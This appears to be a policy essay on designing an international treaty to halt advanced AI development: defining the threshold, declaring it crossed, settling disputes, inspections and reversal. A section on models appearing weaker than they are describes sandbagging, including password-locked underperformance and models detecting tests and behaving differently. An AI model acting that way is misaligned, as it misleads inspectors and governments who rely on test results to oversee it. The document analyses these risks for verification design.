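OpenAI's behavior in September suggests that a written standard makes such evasion harder. Along with Brockman's remarks, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and kept the most advanced cyber abilities from most customers. It made no official finding about AGI. It had no comparable test for AGI and no safeguards that such a finding would require.

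The threshold would be harder to redefine if the parties fixed the test's questions, software and pass mark before signing, and neither could change them alone. But they would also be bound by any mistakes in the test. If governments had agreed in 2013 to halt AI development when a chatbot fooled 30% of judges in five-minute conversations, the chatbot Eugene Goostman would have triggered the halt in 2014, years before there was a good reason for one. A fixed test can also fail to trigger a needed halt if it leaves out an ability that later turns out to matter.

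The parties could avoid the worst surprises by running the test on every leading model before signing and attaching the results to the agreement. Negotiators who expected no current model to meet the threshold would find out if they were wrong while they could still change the text. If the results placed Astra below the threshold, a government that later wanted to count an equally capable model as above it would have to explain the difference. This approach borrows the one real advantage of the 2023 pause letter, which compared new systems with a model that anybody could try. The parties would have to keep Astra available, and a list made in 2026 would be little help in judging a system with very different strengths.

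### How "superintelligence" lost its meaning in official use

Governments can also redefine a term without meaning to affect any treaty. On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* (Stan, 2026). The new name was not among the options he had given his followers in a poll, which were "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. "Superior" led with about 41% of the vote on both Truth Social and X, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026).

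Tech Times UK points out that the speech did not by itself change the legal name of AI. It is unclear whether Trump had the technical meaning of "super intelligence" in mind, but his usage applies the term to all AI, including spam filters. Sanders and Casar introduced S. 5493 the next day. The renaming shouldn't affect their bill much, because it contains its own definition and American courts normally apply a statute's definition over everyday or official usage.

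Texts that use the word "superintelligence" without defining it have a bigger problem. If the United States and China issued a joint statement promising not to build superintelligence, it would forbid the whole industry under Trump's usage. Neither government would accept that, so American officials would have to say that the word meant something else in this document. China could then offer its own meaning. In the same speech, Trump also rejected global control of the technology and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", which would make a promise not to build it sound like agreeing to lose.

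Drafters can protect themselves by keeping "AGI" and "superintelligence" out of the operative clauses. They could instead write "covered system" and define it in an annex by named tests and scores. The two terms could still appear in the preamble, where politicians can use them freely.

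## Who declares the threshold crossed and how disputes are settled

Even if a treaty defines "covered system" by named tests and scores, somebody has to declare that a system qualifies, and whoever loses by the declaration will probably dispute it. OpenAI and Microsoft faced this problem for about seven years because their contracts contained an AGI trigger. The trigger would have shifted money and rights between the two companies without halting AI development, but the case shows how parties behave when a lot depends on whether a system counts as AGI.

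### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology. Those rights would have become void once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI said its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, Fortune (2024) reported.

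Microsoft had agreed to lose valuable rights if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, a vague term. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. It became much less comfortable once Microsoft had invested $13 billion. During later negotiations, Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* described the clause as a source of growing tension.

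The companies changed the trigger several times:

| Terms | Who decides | Test for AGI | What a declaration would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board | Able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares and an expert panel verifies | Unpublished | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
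| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Apparently nothing |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, which The Information reported in December 2024. It was the total profit that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but the reported test was whether OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to generate that much, which requires a forecast. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Profit would also be a bad trigger for a halt, because a company could postpone the halt by spending its revenue on more chips, and a system that could take down a power grid might never earn anything.

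Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel had to verify its declaration. The terms also lowered the stakes of a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived first (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, roughly 20% according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, would continue until the panel verified AGI. But the companies did not publish the panel's members, its criteria or a definition of AGI, an omission criticized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

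The clause seems to have ended on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman declared that September that the AGI era had begun, apparently at no cost to Microsoft.

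Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, while the clause was still in force, and there is no sign that the panel ever met. A treaty should therefore specify what counts as a declaration, so that nobody can start a halt, or claim that one has started, based on an interview.

Who gains from a declaration matters even more. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft had to worry that OpenAI would declare it too early. Under a halt treaty, the developer would lose by declaring, so everyone else would have to worry that it would never declare the threshold crossed.

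The companies eventually replaced a disputed event with dates and a cap on payments. Reuters compares this kind of change to the history of catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster. After a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered, the industry moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer signs deals that stop at AGI, but The Information reports that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI may still depend on it. GeekWire found that the public filings redact the milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days.

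Governments can only partly copy this solution. The companies could replace AGI with a date in their payment schedule because they mainly wanted certainty about money. Governments can use a date to trigger a halt only if they are willing to stop AI development on that date, regardless of what AI can do by then.

### Five ways to decide

Suppose a treaty halts development when any system scores 80 on an agreed set of tests. An American company finishes a model, and the American test body gives it 74 while the Chinese body gives it 83. Both used approved questions, but the Chinese testers gave the model ten times as much computing time per task, and the treaty doesn't specify how much to allow.

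| Procedure | Who can delay a halt | Who can force a halt | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer | The developer | No halt, because the company cites the 74 |
| Expert panel | Anyone who can block appointments or ask for more tests | A majority of the panel | Probably a third test, and a decision weeks later |
| Automatic test result | Whoever controls access to the model | Either test body, if the highest score counts | A halt if the highest score counts, but none if the average of 78.5 does |
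| Vote of states | Any group large enough to block the vote | A large enough majority | No halt if the United States has a veto |
| Presumption that the developer must rebut | Nobody, after one valid score of 80 or more | Either test body | A halt until the company shows that the 83 is wrong |

A company's own declaration that its model has crossed a threshold can have some value, as OpenAI showed when it reported GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity risk. But that report only slowed and restricted a release, and a company would need much more public spirit to make a declaration that would shut it down.

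An expert panel could find out why the scores differ, which no other procedure does by itself, but governments would be reluctant to hand it a broad question. Finke points out that a council might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the governments that appointed it, or be more or less cautious, and that the governments would see this as a loss of sovereignty. They would have less to object to if the question were narrow, such as whether the 83 is a valid score under the annex. The parties should also appoint the panel, with substitutes, before any dispute arises. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members left to hear cases.

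An automatic trigger is faster and leaves nobody to lobby. It resembles the wind-speed trigger in a catastrophe bond, except that developers can train a model to score below the threshold. The power to decide passes to whoever wrote the rule for combining conflicting test results. Suppose each of two test bodies has a 10% chance of scoring a safe model above the line and a 20% chance of scoring a dangerous one below it, and that their errors are independent. If one high score is enough for a halt, the chance of a false alarm is 19% (1 − 0.9²) and the chance of a miss is 4% (0.2²). If both bodies must agree, the figures are 1% and 36%. Real errors would overlap, since a dangerous model that scored low with one body would probably score low with the other.

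The result of a vote can depend on what happens when neither side has enough support. Under one arms control treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. Under another, the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Suppose 40 states vote on whether to halt development of an American model, and 22 trust a Chinese score that puts it above the threshold while 18 trust an American score that puts it below. The halt fails if it needs two-thirds in favor, but takes effect if two-thirds must vote against it to block it.

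A presumption against the developer gives the quickest protection, but it is hard to rebut because no test can prove that a model can't do something. The developer could realistically win only by finding a fault in the test that produced the score of 83, such as leaked questions. A country that was behind might also use a test that gives high scores too easily to stop its rival. That temptation is weaker if the halt binds every party, though the country that was behind would still have less to lose.

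The most workable arrangement probably combines three of these. A valid score of 80 or more from either body would automatically start a halt. A panel chosen in advance would then have 30 days to uphold or overturn the halt, which would stand if the panel failed to decide. In the example, the score of 83 would stop development, and the panel would then rule on the dispute over the computing budget. If development continued during a dispute, time horizons growing at the recent pace would increase by about 21% in 30 days and tenfold during a year in court.

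### Whether a treaty needs a precise definition

Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, wants an international halt but doesn't think it has to wait for an agreed definition of superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that many people want "a crisp definition" but that he doesn't think a standard one exists. He defines it as a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. He compares the gap to that between a person and a mouse or an ant. He also admits that it is hard to tell where the dangerous zone begins. MIRI's proposal therefore relies on a cap on training compute, which he calls somewhat conservative.

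Critics reply that rivals will exploit vague terms, and arms control gives them some evidence. The CTBT bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. The nuclear powers had disagreed about which small experiments the treaty should allow, and leaving the term undefined let them finish the text. The United States reads the ban as covering any explosive yield and has accused Russia of breaking that standard, which Russia denies. Even so, the CTBT has been fairly successful for a treaty that has never entered into force. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test.

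The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not define "nuclear explosion". This did little harm because seismometers can detect any explosion of military importance, so people argue only about tiny ones. With AI, people disagree most about the systems they fear most, which makes the CTBT a weaker precedent than it first appears.

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, and has no list of banned germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, but adds lists of chemicals that countries must declare and inspectors must check. The 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, showed the value of this combination. The Novichok nerve agent used there was not on the lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal, and the parties added Novichoks to the lists in 2019.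 The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after joining it. The lack of inspections probably did more damage than the broad wording, since nobody could have mistaken that program for peaceful research.

A developer's purpose is a less useful test for general AI than for chemical weapons. Nerve agents have few peaceful uses, but a company trying to build superintelligence can sincerely say that it wants to cure cancer. Drafters could instead borrow the phrase "types and quantities" from the Chemical Weapons Convention and ask whether a system has much more general ability than its stated purpose requires. A model for predicting protein structures, for example, doesn't need to be good at persuasion.

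The most useful precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. A bomb can be made with less, since the one dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg, and critics have long called the figure too high. It helps inspectors decide how often and how thoroughly to check, but it isn't a legal allowance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons has no number in it, and a country that has promised not to build them can't hide 7 kg and claim to be in compliance.

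A halt treaty could work the same way, with a broad ban on developing superintelligence and a score, time horizon or compute limit for deciding when inspectors should act. The parties could then change the number without reopening the treaty. States can also exploit a precise limit if it stands alone. After the Washington Naval Treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, navies built a class of ships right up to the limit.

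Waiting for complete agreement also has drawbacks. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported, and they have yet to decide whether those rules will be binding. Disputes about what counts as an autonomous weapon took up some of that time, but a perfect definition would not have ended the United States' and Russia's resistance to binding rules.

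Criminal law leaves less room for vagueness, because people must be able to tell in advance what counts as an offence. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that ordinary people can't understand, and the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar requirement. Broad language can also produce absurd prosecutions. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's door and mailbox, causing a minor burn on the rival's thumb. The Supreme Court ruled that the law didn't cover such an ordinary crime.

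Governments can accept a broad duty toward each other and write narrow offences for their own citizens, such as training above a stated number of FLOP without a license or hiding a model from inspectors. An engineer can know whether she has done either of those things. She shouldn't face prison for having "materially advanced toward" superintelligence, because she can't know whether she has.

### Models that appear weaker than they are

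Every procedure for declaring the threshold crossed or settling a dispute depends on test results. Once a high score stops development, the people who control the models will want low scores, so most serious errors will make models look weaker than they are.

Some low scores come from weak elicitation, which means testers did not do enough to draw out a model's best performance with tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large this effect can be even when nobody is dishonest. A low score proves only that those testers couldn't get more out of the model with the setup they used.

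A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose. Researchers have trained models that do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password, and a company could give inspectors such a model and withhold the password. Further training on a modest number of correct solutions often restores the hidden ability. This works best when testers have the right answers, so it will be least reliable for abilities that exceed any human expert's.

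A model might underperform without anyone intending it. The treaty and years of commentary on it would be in the training data, so a capable model could have learned that a score of 80 leads to a halt. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Inspectors can make tests harder to detect by using tasks copied from real work, but these are harder to score. They can also compare the test results with the model's work for the company's own staff, where poor performance would be difficult to fake for several months.

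Testing can't show that a model has crossed the threshold if the testers don't know the model exists. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and a halt rule would give them a reason to stop announcing the strongest ones. Inspectors would therefore need to account for computing power much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of full speed performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company's declared training runs add up to 1 × 10^26, it should have to show how it used the other two-thirds. Much of it may have gone to serving customers, and the company would have records of that.

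### The access inspectors would need

To check for all of this, inspectors would need:

- the trained model itself, including unfinished versions, on computers that the developer can't alter during the test
- a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests
- permission to train it further
- the developer's best tools and its own internal test results
- logs showing how it used its chips
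- private interviews with staff, and legal protection for those who report a hidden model

Companies will resist much of this list. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated a deal in 2026 to test each other's models, but abandoned it after reaching the contract stage. If two companies in the same country couldn't agree on that, an American company is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors who want a copy of its best model.

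Nuclear experts have worked on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Their usual answer is an "information barrier", a device that both sides have examined and that shows only a yes or no. The AI equivalent would be a sealed data center in which the model runs on jointly inspected computers and only the scores come out. This would protect the model but make it harder for testers to elicit its full abilities, because they improve their methods by reading what a model did wrong. They could read the outputs inside the facility and leave their notes there. Both governments would still have to trust that the computers had no hidden way to send data out, and no rival states have yet tried such an arrangement with a frontier model.

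### Reversing a halt

A halt caused by a false alarm should be easier to reverse than a correct one. But in both cases the company would ask to have the halt lifted, say its model is harmless and offer a new, lower score as proof. That score would be weak evidence, because the developer would have a strong incentive to make the model underperform. The panel should therefore keep the halt in place unless someone can explain the original high score. For example, if the Chinese body's 83 came from leaked questions, and the model scored 74 on fresh ones with the same computing budget, the panel could lift the halt with some confidence.

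The parties also need to decide who can lift a mistaken halt. If both governments must agree, the one that is behind can refuse and use the time to catch up in fields the halt doesn't cover. The panel should therefore be able to lift a halt by itself when it finds that the test was invalid. Ending a correct halt would require the parties to agree that they could now manage the danger, and governments should make that decision.

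Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set out specific conditions that would end the whole agreement. A fixed term followed by a vote on renewal would be simple and has good precedents. But companies that expected the halt to lapse could spend the time preparing for rapid development afterward, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organization, set up at the start, specifies the conditions for safe development.

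Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. The appeal has to be considerably faster than that, or a government convinced that a halt was a false alarm will prefer to withdraw. Withdrawal can also create a new dispute, as when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and other countries refused to accept that its withdrawal was lawful.

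A quick reversal is useful only if the company can resume work. At $2 an hour for each chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million. The company could reduce that loss by using the chips to run older models for customers, and the parties could cover the rest from a common fund. Test bodies would then have less reason to hesitate over a borderline score. The company should have to seal the suspected model but not delete it, because a panel can't restore a deleted model if the alarm proves false. Someone would have to guard the sealed model during the appeal, because several governments might want to steal it.
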